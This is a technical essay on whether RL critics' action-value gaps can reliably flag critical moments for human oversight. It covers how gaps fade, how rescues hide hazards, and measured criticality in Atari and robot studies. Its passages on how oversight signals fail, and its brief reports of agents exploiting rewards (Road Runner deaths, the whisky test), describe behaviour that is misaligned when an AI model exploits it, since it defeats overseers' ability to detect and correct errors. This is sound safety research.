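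Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found an action-value gap with the wrong sign. They trained critics on recordings of a simulated one-legged hopper. One existing method kept the policy close to the recorded actions but did not restrain the values of other actions. When the recordings came from an expert, the highest value among randomly drawn actions exceeded the value of the expert's own action, and the excess grew during training. Taking a maximum over noisy estimates may explain part of this excess. However, the excess was smaller when the recordings came from a less skilled and more varied policy, which suggests that expert data are particularly poor for learning how much worse a bad action is.

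### What pessimistic training does to the gap

Conservative Q-learning is the remedy that Kumar and colleagues propose. It is meant for offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't test an action that it overrates. The method lowers the values of actions that the recordings don't support. In its simplest form, with a separate table entry for each action in each state, the update is

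$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

Here π_β is the share of recorded visits to state s in which action a was taken, μ determines how the penalty is divided among the actions, and α sets its strength. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), α is often between 1 and 10.

Suppose the robot's recordings from the open floor contain the first action 98% of the time and the other two 1% each. With α at 1 and the penalty divided equally among the three actions, the first action's estimated value rises from 90 to 90.7, and the others fall from 89 and 88 to 56.7 and 55.7. The spread grows from 2 to 35 after one update, although all three actions are still safe. If the recordings had contained the three actions equally often, the spread would have stayed at 2.

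A more common version puts most of the penalty on actions that the critic rates highly. It barely penalizes actions with very low estimates, but its effect depends on the reward scale. If values run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, with the same recordings and α still at 1, one update raises the spread from 0.02 to about 3.1 on the open floor and from 0.8 to about 3.3 on the ramp, so the spread barely distinguishes the two states any longer.

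Kumar and colleagues prove that the method is "gap-expanding" if α is large enough, meaning that it exaggerates how much better the recorded actions are than untested ones. This helps them stop an agent from choosing untested actions. A reviewer might also want to know when every alternative to the agent's usual action is untested. But for a skilled agent with steady habits, that is true almost everywhere, so the gap would mostly measure how consistently the agent repeats its usual actions.

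Other training rules widen the gap regardless of how rare an action is. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) changed the update so that the value of an action that leaves the agent in the same state assumes the agent will repeat it. In their example, an agent can keep eating cake at the risk of ending up in a bad state. The ordinary gap measures the value lost by eating once and then abstaining, while the new gap measures the value lost by eating until the agent reaches the bad state. At γ = 0.99, the gap nearly doubles. The best action stays the same, and the wider gap makes it harder for small errors to change the agent's choice. But a threshold tuned on an ordinary critic would be wrong for one trained with this update.

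### Three kinds of accuracy

A critic is calibrated if its predictions match what happens on average. For example, among all the decisions where it predicts a 70% chance of delivery, the robot should deliver about 70% of the time. We can call this accuracy of *level*. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to improve it by grouping recorded state-action pairs by predicted value and fitting a correction to the predictions. The recordings contain only actions that somebody took, so they provide little evidence for correcting predictions about other actions. And if the correction always keeps higher predictions above lower ones, it can't change how the critic ranks the actions within a state.

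Value estimates have the right *action order* when better actions in a state get higher values, and the right *gap order* when states with wider true gaps get wider estimated gaps. Oversight with a fixed review budget depends on gap order, because the system has to pick the states where the choice of action matters most. Oversight that reviews every state whose estimated gap exceeds a fixed threshold also needs the gaps to be about the right size.

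A critic can do well on one kind of accuracy and badly on another:

- If a critic adds 20 points to every value in the warehouse, its level is wrong everywhere, but every gap is exactly right.
- If a critic is exact everywhere except on the ramp, where it rates all three actions at 90, it hides the widest gap in the building. If the ramp makes up 1% of states, the critic's average error over all actions is only 0.5 points. Measured only on the actions that the robot takes, the error is zero.
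- If a critic rescales each state's values to run from 0 to 1, the action order remains perfect, but every state has a spread of 1. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one scale for a whole batch of states partly for this reason, since separate scaling can magnify trivial differences.

Average value error, which is the usual test of a critic, would favor the second critic over the first.

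### How accurate the critics of capable agents are

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), whose critic estimates state values. Researchers compare actions by applying the critic to the resulting states.

*VinePPO* (2024) tested the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems step by step. The reference value for each state was the average result of 256 completions from that point. The critic predicted these values reasonably well. By the end of training, about 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of the reference, and across the study's tasks the critics' explained variance, a standard measure of how well predictions track outcomes, was between 0.7 and 0.9. But when given five possible next steps sampled from the same state, the critic picked the best one about as often as chance for most of training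 and improved only slightly.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, offer an explanation that they call value flattening. The critic learned to distinguish good answers from bad ones, but its predictions barely moved within an answer, even where the true chance of success changed sharply. In this kind of training, every position in an answer has the same target, the final reward R. The average squared error over the T positions splits into two parts:

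$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The critic's prediction at position t is v_t, and the average prediction is v̄. The second part of the loss grows when predictions vary within an answer, so training pushes them toward their average. Unlimited data would correct this flattening, because the same partial answer would recur with different endings, but in practice a long partial answer seldom occurs twice. The flattening also got worse in a simple maze game as the maze got larger. Flattening is the more dangerous error for oversight, because a step that ruins the answer can look like any other step. Training the critic on only three well-separated positions per answer cut its error by 11% to 36%, depending on the position tested.

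The results for an agent in a simulated household are more encouraging. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of actions that a language-model agent proposed in the text game ALFWorld, and estimated each action's chance of success from three continuations. Among the 195 pairs whose estimates differed, the critic ranked only 57% correctly, and the median gap between the values it gave the two actions was 0.008. Its accuracy was 53% in the half of pairs with the smaller gaps and 71% in the quarter with the largest. In 12 pairs, one action had succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none, and the critic ranked 11 of them correctly.

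Three continuations are a noisy reference, so the critic's real accuracy may be higher than 57%. The critic was accurate enough to be useful. When the agent tried four proposed actions in a copy of the game and took the one whose next state the critic valued most, it succeeded in 70.4% of games, compared with 56.9% when it took the most frequently proposed action. This supports paying more attention to large estimated gaps than to small ones, but it doesn't show how many important choices had small estimated gaps. The 12 extreme pairs don't show this either, because a critic can order two actions correctly by a margin of only 0.001. The agent also proposed all the actions itself, so the experiment didn't test terrible actions that it would never consider.

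Critics for robots show a similar pattern. *RankQ* (2026) tested critics on a cube-stacking task and found that those trained by conservative Q-learning reliably ranked successful actions above random or very noisy ones. They were less accurate when the alternative was a successful action with a little noise added, although their accuracy improved with training.

These experiments mostly test whether a critic estimates the level of values accurately and ranks the actions within a state correctly. The work on value flattening comes closest to testing whether a critic ranks states correctly by the size of their gaps. It compares true and predicted changes in value from one position to the next, and the critic failed that test. A good score on the usual tests is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer can use a critic's estimated gaps to find the right states to check.

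### Checks and corrections

An *ensemble* is a set of critics trained separately, usually from different starting weights or on different samples of the data. Where they disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. A builder should check how much they disagree about the gap itself, rather than about each action's value. Suppose one critic rates the actions on the open floor at 95, 94 and 93, and another rates them at 85, 84 and 83. Both critics give a spread of 2, even though they differ by 10 points on every action. Combining the highest estimate of the best action with the lowest estimate of the worst would give a spread of 12. In the formal setup of *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each member of the ensemble supplies a whole list of action values, so a builder can compute one gap per member and report the range.

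An ensemble can also reduce noise if the builder averages the action values before computing the gap. With five critics and independent errors, the false spread for five actions falls from 2.33s to 1.04s. Averaging five separately computed gaps would leave it at 2.33s.

An ensemble of critics can require up to five times as much training and computation, and its members may all make the same mistake. *RE-SAC* (2026), a study of bus fleet control, points out that an error common to all members produces no disagreement. Kumar and colleagues found that even the lowest prediction among 20 critics overestimated the hopper's results by thousands of points or more.

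Disagreement among critics may be least informative about the actions at the bottom of the spread. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) studied ensembles of models that predict what an action will lead to. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.678 with actual error for actions from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 for random actions. These models weren't critics, but critics face the same lack of data. *UNIQ* (2026), by contrast, treats disagreement as a good indicator that an action is unfamiliar. Both papers can be right, because disagreement may indicate that the critics lack data without indicating how large their errors are.

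A *double estimator* chooses an action with one set of estimates and evaluates it with another. Van Hasselt introduced it in *Double Q-learning* to counter overestimation, and found that it can underestimate instead. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver adapted it to deep networks, where it brought predicted values much closer to the actual results. Their version takes the second set of estimates from an older copy of the same network, so the two sets share many errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as partial.

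Even with better training targets, noise can still create a spread when the system calculates the gap. To correct for this, a builder can use one critic to pick the best and worst actions and a second, independent critic to measure the difference between them. The second critic's errors are unrelated to the choice, so if all actions are equally good, the average gap is zero. With errors of 5 points, the measured spread on the ramp would average about 79, slightly below the true 80, because the first critic sometimes picks the wrong worst action. But the two critics need separate data, so each has less to learn from, and neither learns anything about actions missing from both sets.

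*Monte Carlo rollouts* estimate an action's value without the critic. The agent repeatedly starts from a saved state, takes the action and continues to the end, and the average result is the estimate. This requires a simulator or another way to restore the state, and smaller gaps need more rollouts. If success rates are near one half, about 8 rollouts per action are enough to measure a gap of 0.5 with a standard error of half the gap. The median gap of 0.008 in ALFWorld would take about 31,000. Rollouts are therefore practical for checking a sample of wide gaps. If the sample also includes states where the critic estimates a narrow gap, they can also find wide gaps that it missed.

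Too few rollouts make equally good actions appear to differ in value. If five actions each succeed half the time, the highest and lowest success rates estimated from three rollouts per action will differ by 0.64 on average, even though the true difference is 0. With 256 rollouts per action, the average difference falls to about 0.07.

A builder can also train a scorer directly on measured differences in outcomes. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) does this for a tool-using agent by comparing what happened after different actions from the same checkpoint. One part of its training objective penalizes predicted differences that are too small or have the wrong sign, but not ones that are too large, so the rest of the objective has to keep the predicted gaps from growing.

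*Conformal* methods turn a sample of measured errors into a bound. Suppose rollouts have measured the true gap in 99 randomly chosen states, and the builder sorts these states by how far the critic's estimate fell short, from smallest to largest. If the 90th shortfall is 12 points, then adding 12 to the estimated gap in a new state gives an upper bound that holds with a probability of at least 90%. This works for any critic and any distribution of errors, as long as the new state comes from the same source as the sample. That stops being true when the agent is retrained or moved to another building.

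The 90% is also an average over all states. If one state in a hundred is critical, the bound can fail in every critical state and still hold 99% of the time. The builder could calibrate on critical states alone, but would first need a way to find them that doesn't rely on the critic.

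## Dangers the value function forgets or never learns

A critic can estimate a gap well at one point in training and lose it later, even though the agent performs just as well. In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tracked the gap as deep Q-networks trained and saw it grow and then fade, with no matching drop in the agents' scores. Other dangers may never produce a gap, because people keep rescuing the agent or because the reward doesn't count the harm.

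### Gaps that fade while performance holds

The researchers began with a continuous version of the cliff maze that Karino and colleagues had used. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for hitting a cliff, which ends the episode. The only way through is a passage 0.3 units high. Every move covers 0.5 units, so moving up or down inside the passage always hits a cliff, and the variance of the action values there should be high.

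Ten agents each trained for 2,000 episodes. Five made fewer random moves over time on a fixed schedule, while the other five followed an adaptive schedule that cut random moves only when the average reward improved. Rewards leveled off at around episode 1,200 under both schedules, with no significant difference between them. The passage stood out early in training but later faded under the fixed schedule, whereas it continued to stand out under the adaptive one.

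Lack of practice can't explain the difference, since the fixed-schedule agents visited the passage about 5,700 times on average and the adaptive ones about 6,033 times. The researchers suggest that the difference came from the actions the agents tried there, and that a critic needs varied experience of a critical state, but their data fit this explanation poorly. The fixed-schedule agents, which lost the gap, kept trying the fatal moves until about episode 750, while the adaptive agents, which kept it, mostly moved left and right. The researchers acknowledge that a high variance may reflect uncertainty rather than real danger. The adaptive agents may have kept a wide gap partly because their critics had less evidence about the fatal moves.

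The second test used a highway simulator with five actions: change lane left or right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. The researchers trained five agents per schedule for 50,000 steps and computed the variance in four hand-built hazards. In one, the car has to pass between other vehicles without slowing down, because traffic is close behind. Under the fixed schedule, the average gap at the hazards rose for roughly the first 1,000 episodes and then fell in all four, while rewards continued to improve. Under the adaptive schedule, the gap persisted or grew in three hazards, although the runs differed a lot, and in the fourth it shrank after episode 1,500. Both groups ended with similar rewards.

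A study this small can show that good performance doesn't guarantee a lasting gap, but not how common fading is or what causes it. The maze maps come from a single run per schedule. They are also normalized, so they show the size of the passage's gap only relative to the rest of the maze. On the highway, some of the decline may be correct, because a better driver can recover from a lane change that would have made a beginner crash. That explanation doesn't apply to the maze, where going up or down in the passage is fatal however good the agent becomes.

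### Why agents forget disasters they no longer have

An agent that learns to avoid a disaster also stops collecting examples of it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) showed the consequences with a simple game in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. A player on a hill earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. A deep Q-network quickly learned to turn back before falling. With further training, it began always moving uphill, fell, and had to relearn to turn back.

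The cause is the replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the training algorithm draws small random batches. Suppose the warehouse robot's buffer holds 50,000 steps, 500 of them falls from the ramp, and each batch contains 32 steps. Just over a quarter of batches include a fall. Once the robot stops falling, new steps replace the old ones, and after another 50,000 steps no falls remain. If updates on ordinary steps then shift the network's estimates for the fatal actions, nothing in the buffer corrects them.

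A bigger buffer only slows the forgetting. Even if the builder keeps every step, the same 500 falls make up 0.01% of the data after 5 million steps, and only about one batch in 300 includes one. Lipton and colleagues also point out that a large negative reward for disasters doesn't help once the examples are gone from the buffer.

Saunders and colleagues found the same problem in Pong. They made the penalty for a catastrophe larger than anything the agent could gain, yet an agent that had mastered the game still attempted about one catastrophe per 100 episodes. When they switched learning off, the rate fell to 0.3 per 100 episodes, and to zero if the agent also always took its most probable action. With learning on, the network's probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. These agents learned a policy directly, so the experiment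 shows that they forgot a danger, but it doesn't show an action-value gap fading. It also suggests that a team can avoid further forgetting by freezing the critic, as long as it checks the version it freezes.

For agents that have to keep learning, Lipton and colleagues store dangerous states separately. After each disaster, the last few states before it go into a danger buffer that is never emptied. A second network, the fear model, learns to predict whether a disaster is near, and half of its training examples come from that buffer. Its prediction, multiplied by a constant, lowers the target for the action value. On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes. Training the ordinary network on its disasters more often did not help.

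The number of states stored before each disaster also matters for oversight. In a pole-balancing game, some fear models gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to recover. Agents whose fear models also gave mild warnings earlier did better. The method didn't always reduce disasters. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents with a fear model scored higher but died about as often.

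### How rescues shrink the gap

Good oversight can remove disasters from the data even faster than good play does. On the ramp, the robot's three actions are worth 90, 20 and 10 when it is on its own. Suppose the gap raises a flag, a person comes to watch, and the person catches the robot after 95% of its wrong moves. The person then completes 85% of those deliveries. If the critic learns from how each run ended, the value of the worst action becomes

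$$0.95\times 85+0.05\times 10\approx 81$$

The critic values the middle action at about 82, so the estimated spread falls from 80 to 9. With a threshold of 15, the system no longer flags the ramp and the person stops coming, although the true spread without a person is still 80. If the critic's estimate moves 1% of the way toward each new result, the robot has to make the worst move ten times without help before the system flags the ramp again. The person then resumes the rescues, and the estimated spread starts to shrink again.

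Researchers who train robots with human help have recognized the first half of this loop. *ReF-HIL* (2026) notes that when a person rescues a run, its eventual success can raise the estimated values of the robot's earlier mistakes. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that treat every step of a rescued run alike, because they give the robot's errors part of the credit for the person's success.

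When a person or program blocks an action before it happens, the estimated gap depends on which action the log records. If the log pairs the robot's proposed action with the outcome of the safe replacement, driving off the ramp looks as good as staying on it, and the gap disappears. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses this pairing on purpose. Its task policy pursues the reward, and its recovery policy takes over when danger is near. Without the pairing, the task policy rarely completed its task because it couldn't connect its proposals with their results. The pairing does no harm in this system because a separate safety critic learns from the actions the robot actually carried out. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a set of tools for research on safe driving, also recommends storing both the proposed and the executed action. Anyone who uses the gap to direct oversight needs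 to know which action the critic learned from.

### Learning from runs that people rescued

One remedy is to record a rescue as a failure. Saunders and colleagues replaced each blocked action with a safe one and penalized the agent for choosing the blocked action. If the warehouse log counts every rescued delivery as a 0, the ramp's values become 90, 1 and 0.5, and the ramp stays flagged. The new spread of 89.5 slightly overstates the true 80, because some of the rescued robots would have recovered by themselves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) gives theoretical support for the penalty. It proves that if an intervention ends the run with a penalty, and the agent always has an action that avoids intervention, the best policy never triggers one.

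The penalty also makes safe situations look dangerous when a supervisor intervenes needlessly. Suppose a nervous supervisor on the open floor takes over after 30% of the moves worth 88. The recorded value of those moves drops to about 62 and the spread rises from 2 to 28, which is enough to raise a flag. The supervisor returns in response to the flag, and more needless takeovers keep the spread wide.

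It can also be hard to tell which action deserves the penalty. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyzed real interventions and found that the value of the robot's latest action, relative to the best one available, was nearly the same whether or not the person stepped in. People tended to take over after progress had stalled or reversed. A penalty on the last action before the takeover may therefore miss the error that caused the problem, although temporal-difference learning can pass some of the penalty back to that error.

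*ROVE* (2026), a training method for humanoid robots, places the penalty later, at the end of an adjustment period after a person takes control. During this period, people often hesitate or pull the robot's hand back before they make progress. Everything before the penalty counts as part of a failure, and only the clean recovery afterward counts as success. On a whiteboard-erasing task, one version of the robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials (65%) with the penalty there and 10 of 20 (50%) with the penalty at the moment of takeover.

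Leaving rescued outcomes out of the training targets avoids having to choose a penalty, but deleting the rescued runs can make the value estimates worse. Suppose 100 robots take the ramp action, which is worth 20. Twenty recover unaided, and people rescue the other 80. If the builder deletes the rescued runs, only the 20 successes remain, and the action appears to be worth 100, more than the correct action. It is better to keep each run up to the takeover and estimate what the robot would have achieved alone from there, for example with a simulator in which nobody steps in.

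The choice of learning rule can help keep human interruptions from distorting the learned values. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how people could interrupt an agent repeatedly without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. They compared Q-learning with Sarsa, whose target uses the next action taken. If a person grabs the controls of a tilting robot, Sarsa's target includes the value of the person's action, while Q-learning's still uses the action with the highest estimated value. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning converges to the values of the uninterrupted task, and that Sarsa does too if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

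The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly, so people can't interrupt it every time. One schedule that satisfies the proof allows interruptions at most 90% of the time after 100 visits to a state. On a real ramp, this would mean letting some robots fall. The proof also applies only to a finite table of values, not to a neural network, which can forget. If a person saves the robot with a move the robot could also make, Q-learning may credit the earlier mistake with that recovery before the robot has learned to perform it.

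Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the result to other ways of changing an agent's actions and found a drawback. In one test, a supervisor could stop the Q-learning agent unless it first disabled an off switch, and the agent left the switch alone. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random, and it drank the whisky. A critic that ignores interruptions may therefore also ignore damage to the agent's own ability to act, and so underestimate the gap between a safe action and one that would break a motor. Langlois and Everitt note that the designer can avoid this in the whisky test by logging the intended moves instead of the executed ones.

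### Harms missing from the reward

None of these remedies helps if the reward doesn't count the harm. Suppose the warehouse robot can take either of two aisles, and both give it a 90% chance of delivering the load. It has a 5% chance of bumping into a worker in one aisle and a 0.1% chance in the other. If a bump doesn't reduce the reward or delay the delivery, the two action values are equal and the gap between them is zero. A better critic would only bring the estimated gap closer to zero.

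In their Pong experiment, Saunders and colleagues defined it as a catastrophe for the paddle to come near the bottom of the screen, which carries no penalty in the ordinary game. Agents without oversight did it more than 10,000 times. In Road Runner, the reward favored the harmful action. By dying at the right moment, the agent could repeat the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An accurate critic would rate that death as the best action. Even if the gap were wide enough to trigger a review, a reviewer who relied on the critic's ranking would approve the wrong move.

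A separate harm critic estimates the chance of a specified harm instead of the reward. The safety critic that Thananjeyan and colleagues use follows the rule

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

where c is 1 if the state already breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise. With γ at 1, this is the probability that the agent ever breaks the rule. For the two aisles, the harm critic would give 5% and 0.1%, a difference that the reward critic can't detect. Unlike a gap, it can also recognize a state where every action is dangerous, such as the slide toward the shelf.

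Thananjeyan and colleagues trained their safety critic on deliberate violations before the robot started its task, for instance by steering it toward the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task of pulling out one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. Skipping this pretraining hurt results much more than never updating the safety critic and recovery policy afterward, so a builder may be able to freeze a harm critic to keep it from forgetting. In most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, which means the critic had usually detected the danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that such a system could call a person instead of relying on the recovery policy. *SEVI* (2026) still uses this combination on real robots, with a safety critic and a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations.

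A harm critic can't detect a harm that nobody thought of, because somebody has to name the harm and supply examples. Rescues can also distort its estimates. The safety critic in Recovery RL estimates the risk for the whole system, including future help from the recovery policy. If a person provides that help, the estimated risk of driving close to the edge falls as the person gets better at catching the robot, and the estimate is too low once the person leaves.

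### Warning signs

A team can detect a fading gap by saving a fixed set of known hazards and computing the gap for each at every training checkpoint, as Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues did with their four highway scenes. For the warehouse, the set might include the ramp and the glass door, with some stretches of open floor for comparison. If the ramp's gap drops from 80 to 9 while the open floor's stays at 2, the critic may have forgotten the hazard, even if deliveries are going well. The agent may instead have learned to recover from mistakes, so the team should first have it make the wrong move in a simulator and see whether it recovers without help. The team should also keep some of the hazards out of the training data, because training on a hazard can preserve its gap while others fade. The check can't detect fading gaps for hazards that nobody has listed.

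The number of flags also needs to be compared with the number of incidents. Fewer flags can mean that the robot has improved. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people spent less and less time correcting the robots, which reached a 100% success rate on nearly all tasks within 1 to 2.5 hours of training. But if flags on the ramp drop from 900 to 50 per 1,000 crossings while the robot still makes ten wrong moves, the critic's estimates probably no longer show the gap between right and wrong moves. The incident count has to include rescues, because otherwise an attentive supervisor's corrections would hide the robot's mistakes.

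This comparison fails if the system always flags the top 10% of states, since the total can't fall. The team can instead track the share of incidents that followed a flag. Serious incidents may be too rare for either measure to change quickly. If so, the fixed hazards are likely to give an earlier warning.

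## Testing the gap against measured consequences

Testing the gap on a fixed set of hazards can only reveal problems with dangers someone has already listed. To find out how well the gap works elsewhere, a builder has to make the agent act wrongly at many moments, including ones with a narrow gap, and measure how much reward it loses. Grushin and colleagues designed such a test for the study that found that 5% of an agent's decisions in Beamrider accounted for 47% of its losses. The test is more useful than that percentage, which is easy to misread.

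### True criticality

Grushin and colleagues define *true criticality* as the reward an agent can expect to lose if random actions replace its next n actions:

$$c(t,n)=\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid\text{usual policy}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid n\text{ random actions, then usual policy}\big]$$

R is the total discounted reward from time t onward. At each random step, every action is equally likely, including the one the agent would have chosen.

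On the warehouse robot's ramp, where the three actions are worth 90, 20 and 10, a random action is worth 40 on average. True criticality for n = 1 is therefore 90 − 40 = 50, which is what best minus average would give if the critic were perfect. A larger n also measures harm that builds up over several moves, which a gap between single actions can't measure. For example, a robot near a ledge may recover from any one wrong move but not from eight in a row.

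Measuring the consequences requires a simulator that can save and restore a state. The researchers run the game up to time t, save it, and let the agent play on to get a baseline. They then return to the saved state, force n random actions, and let the agent continue. They repeat this with new random actions, and their estimate is the average shortfall in reward from the baseline. Each run stops after 459 steps because, at γ = 0.99, later rewards count for less than 1% of their value. The researchers do at least ten repetitions and stop once the estimate is 95% likely to be within 0.2 units of reward of the true value. One baseline run is enough because these games are deterministic, but a less predictable task would need several.

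Even with these shortcuts, measuring two agents in each of two games took about a week on one computer. That is too slow for a live system, which still needs a quick substitute such as the gap, but the slow measurements show how far to trust that substitute.

The researchers considered replacing the agent's action with the one it rates worst, as an attacker might. But the agent may be wrong about which action is worst, and the test would then underestimate the danger. Comparing the agent with a perfect player would avoid this problem but would require finding the perfect policy first. They rejected the variance of action values because it can rank situations wrongly. If one action earns 100 and twenty others earn −100, the variance is about 1,814. If 21 actions earn −100, −90 and so on up to 100, the variance is about 3,667. Yet a random action earns on average about 190 less than the best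 action in the first situation and only 100 less in the second.

### From a gap to a safety margin

The next step is to measure how much loss tends to accompany a gap of a given size. Grushin and colleagues collected 1,000 samples per agent, one per episode. In half of the episodes they picked a moment at random. In the other half they picked the moment whose gap was farthest from the nearest gap already in the sample, because wide gaps are rare in ordinary play. For example, if the sample contained gaps of 2, 3 and 9, and a new episode had gaps of 2.5 and 6, they would pick the 6. Using only this second method would have left too few moments with narrow gaps, which is where any large losses that the gap fails to flag would appear.

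For each n, they plotted measured loss against the gap, smoothed the plot, and drew a curve through the 95th percentile. About 95% of moments with a given gap have a true criticality at or below the curve. The *safety margin* for that gap is the largest tested n for which the curves for that n and every smaller n stay within the loss the builder will tolerate.

Suppose a builder does this for the warehouse robot and gets the following 95th percentiles, in percentage points of delivery chance:

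| Estimated gap | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | Margin for a limit of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 28 | 45 | 16 |
| 20 | 13 | 19 | 27 | 41 | 60 | 71 | 4 |
| 80 | 56 | 63 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 83 | 0 |

At a gap of 20, four random actions lose at most 27 points with 95% confidence, and eight lose up to 41. With a limit of 30 points, the margin is therefore four actions, though it could be as high as seven, since nobody tested five, six or seven. With a limit of 10 points, the margin would be zero, because a single random action can lose 13. The builder stores these results in a table, so the live system only has to compute the gap and look up the margin.

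A margin is easier to interpret than a raw gap. If the designers multiply every reward by ten, the gaps, losses and limit all grow tenfold, but the margins stay the same. Interpreting a margin still requires knowing the time step, because four actions last 0.4 seconds for a robot that makes ten decisions a second and 0.08 seconds for one that makes fifty.

The 95% is the share of moments at which the *average* loss stays within the limit, not the share of runs that end well. An average loss of 27 points lowers the chance of delivery from, say, 90% to 63%. After four random moves, a robot with a margin of 4 may therefore fail to deliver 27 more loads out of every 100, and the margin would still be correct.

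### Results in Pong and Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues tested agents in Pong and Beamrider, a shooting game, with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. In each game, they tested one agent trained with APE-X, which learns action values, and one trained with A3C, which learns a policy that gives a probability for every action. They used the spread of the action values for APE-X and the difference between the logarithms of the highest and lowest action probabilities for A3C.

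The researchers fitted the percentile curves to 800 of the samples (760 after they discarded the widest gaps as too sparse) and tested them on the other 200. A perfect 95% bound would hold in 95% of the test samples. The fitted bounds held in between 93% and 100% of them (errors of +0.02 and −0.05, respectively). With only 200 test samples, a result of 93% could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that the bounds hold on average, but it does little to show whether the gap is informative, because a table that ignored the gap and gave every moment the same bound could also pass. The bounds may also be less reliable at particular gap values. The researchers roughly estimate that each point on a curve rests on the equivalent of 35 to 51 samples, so the actual confidence at that point could be 8 to 10 percentage points below the stated 95%.

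The shape of the curves is better evidence for the gap. In Beamrider, the margins generally shrank as the gap grew, even though the gap predicted individual losses poorly. For the A3C agent, one random action seldom mattered unless the log-probability gap exceeded 5, while 16 random actions noticeably hurt the agent even at a gap of 1. Many moments with very wide gaps had a true criticality near zero for up to four random actions, so a reviewer would have found little at stake.

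The gap failed more clearly in Pong. The A3C agent won by an average of 20 to 21 points out of a possible 21, yet its log-probability gap seemed to understate the importance of moments where it was between 4 and 8. At those moments, the agent was about 55 to 3,000 times as likely to take its most likely action as its least likely one. So an agent can play almost perfectly and still give a misleading signal about which moments matter.

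The method handles such dips by never letting the percentile curve fall as the gap increases. If the bound is 0.8 at one gap and 0.5 at a wider one, the method raises the second to 0.8. This makes the margins more cautious but doesn't repair the ranking, because the table now gives the safer moments the same bound as the more dangerous ones.

In Pong, random actions sometimes left the APE-X agent "confused" after they ended, and it went on to lose a second point. In some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32. A builder who tests only a few values of n could miss a peak that falls between them.

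### From flagged losses to prevented losses

Grushin and colleagues then looked at the step just before each of the Beamrider agents' losses. They left out the Pong agents, which lost points too rarely for this analysis. Flagging 5% of all steps at random would flag the step before about 5% of losses. The 5% of steps with the widest gaps included the step before 47% of losses for the A3C agent and 22% for the APE-X agent.

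Only the 22% measures how well action-value gaps did in this experiment, and it is still more than four times what random flags would achieve. The 47% comes from differences in log action probability. The two agents also differ in how they learned, so the comparison doesn't prove that probabilities are the better signal.

The paper suggests that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent about half of the agent's losses. This doesn't follow from the 47% figure, which counts flags one step before the loss, when the agent may have made the decisive mistake long before. If the game runs at 60 frames a second and each step covers four frames, as is common, one step lasts less than a tenth of a second. The paper leaves studies with human overseers to future work.

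The margins give some idea of how early the warning came. The table shows the average margin across 100 episodes, for two limits on the tolerated loss of reward:

| Agent and limit | 4 steps before loss | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X, 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| APE-X, 1.0 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| A3C, 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
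| A3C, 1.0 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

The APE-X agent's action values gave almost no warning of a loss until the last two steps. Four steps before a loss, its margin was about the same as at any other time. The A3C agent's margin was already well below its average at that point. It may have dropped earlier, but the published results don't go back further.

These results also come from moments that the calibration left out. The researchers took no samples from the last 32 steps of an episode, presumably so that 32 random actions would always fit. The margins just before a loss therefore rely on the assumption that a gap means the same thing there as earlier in the game.

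Reviewing 5% of decisions can be a lot of work. In a 2,000-step episode that ends in one loss, the system raises 100 flags, and at most one of them falls on the step before the loss. If that step is flagged 47% of the time, about one flag in 210 falls on it. Some of the other flags may mark earlier mistakes that a person could have corrected, but the 47% does not count those. The share of preventable losses could be higher or lower than 47%.

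### When the agent's own choice is the mistake

True criticality measures how much worse random actions are than the agent's own, so it is low wherever the agent's policy is bad. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

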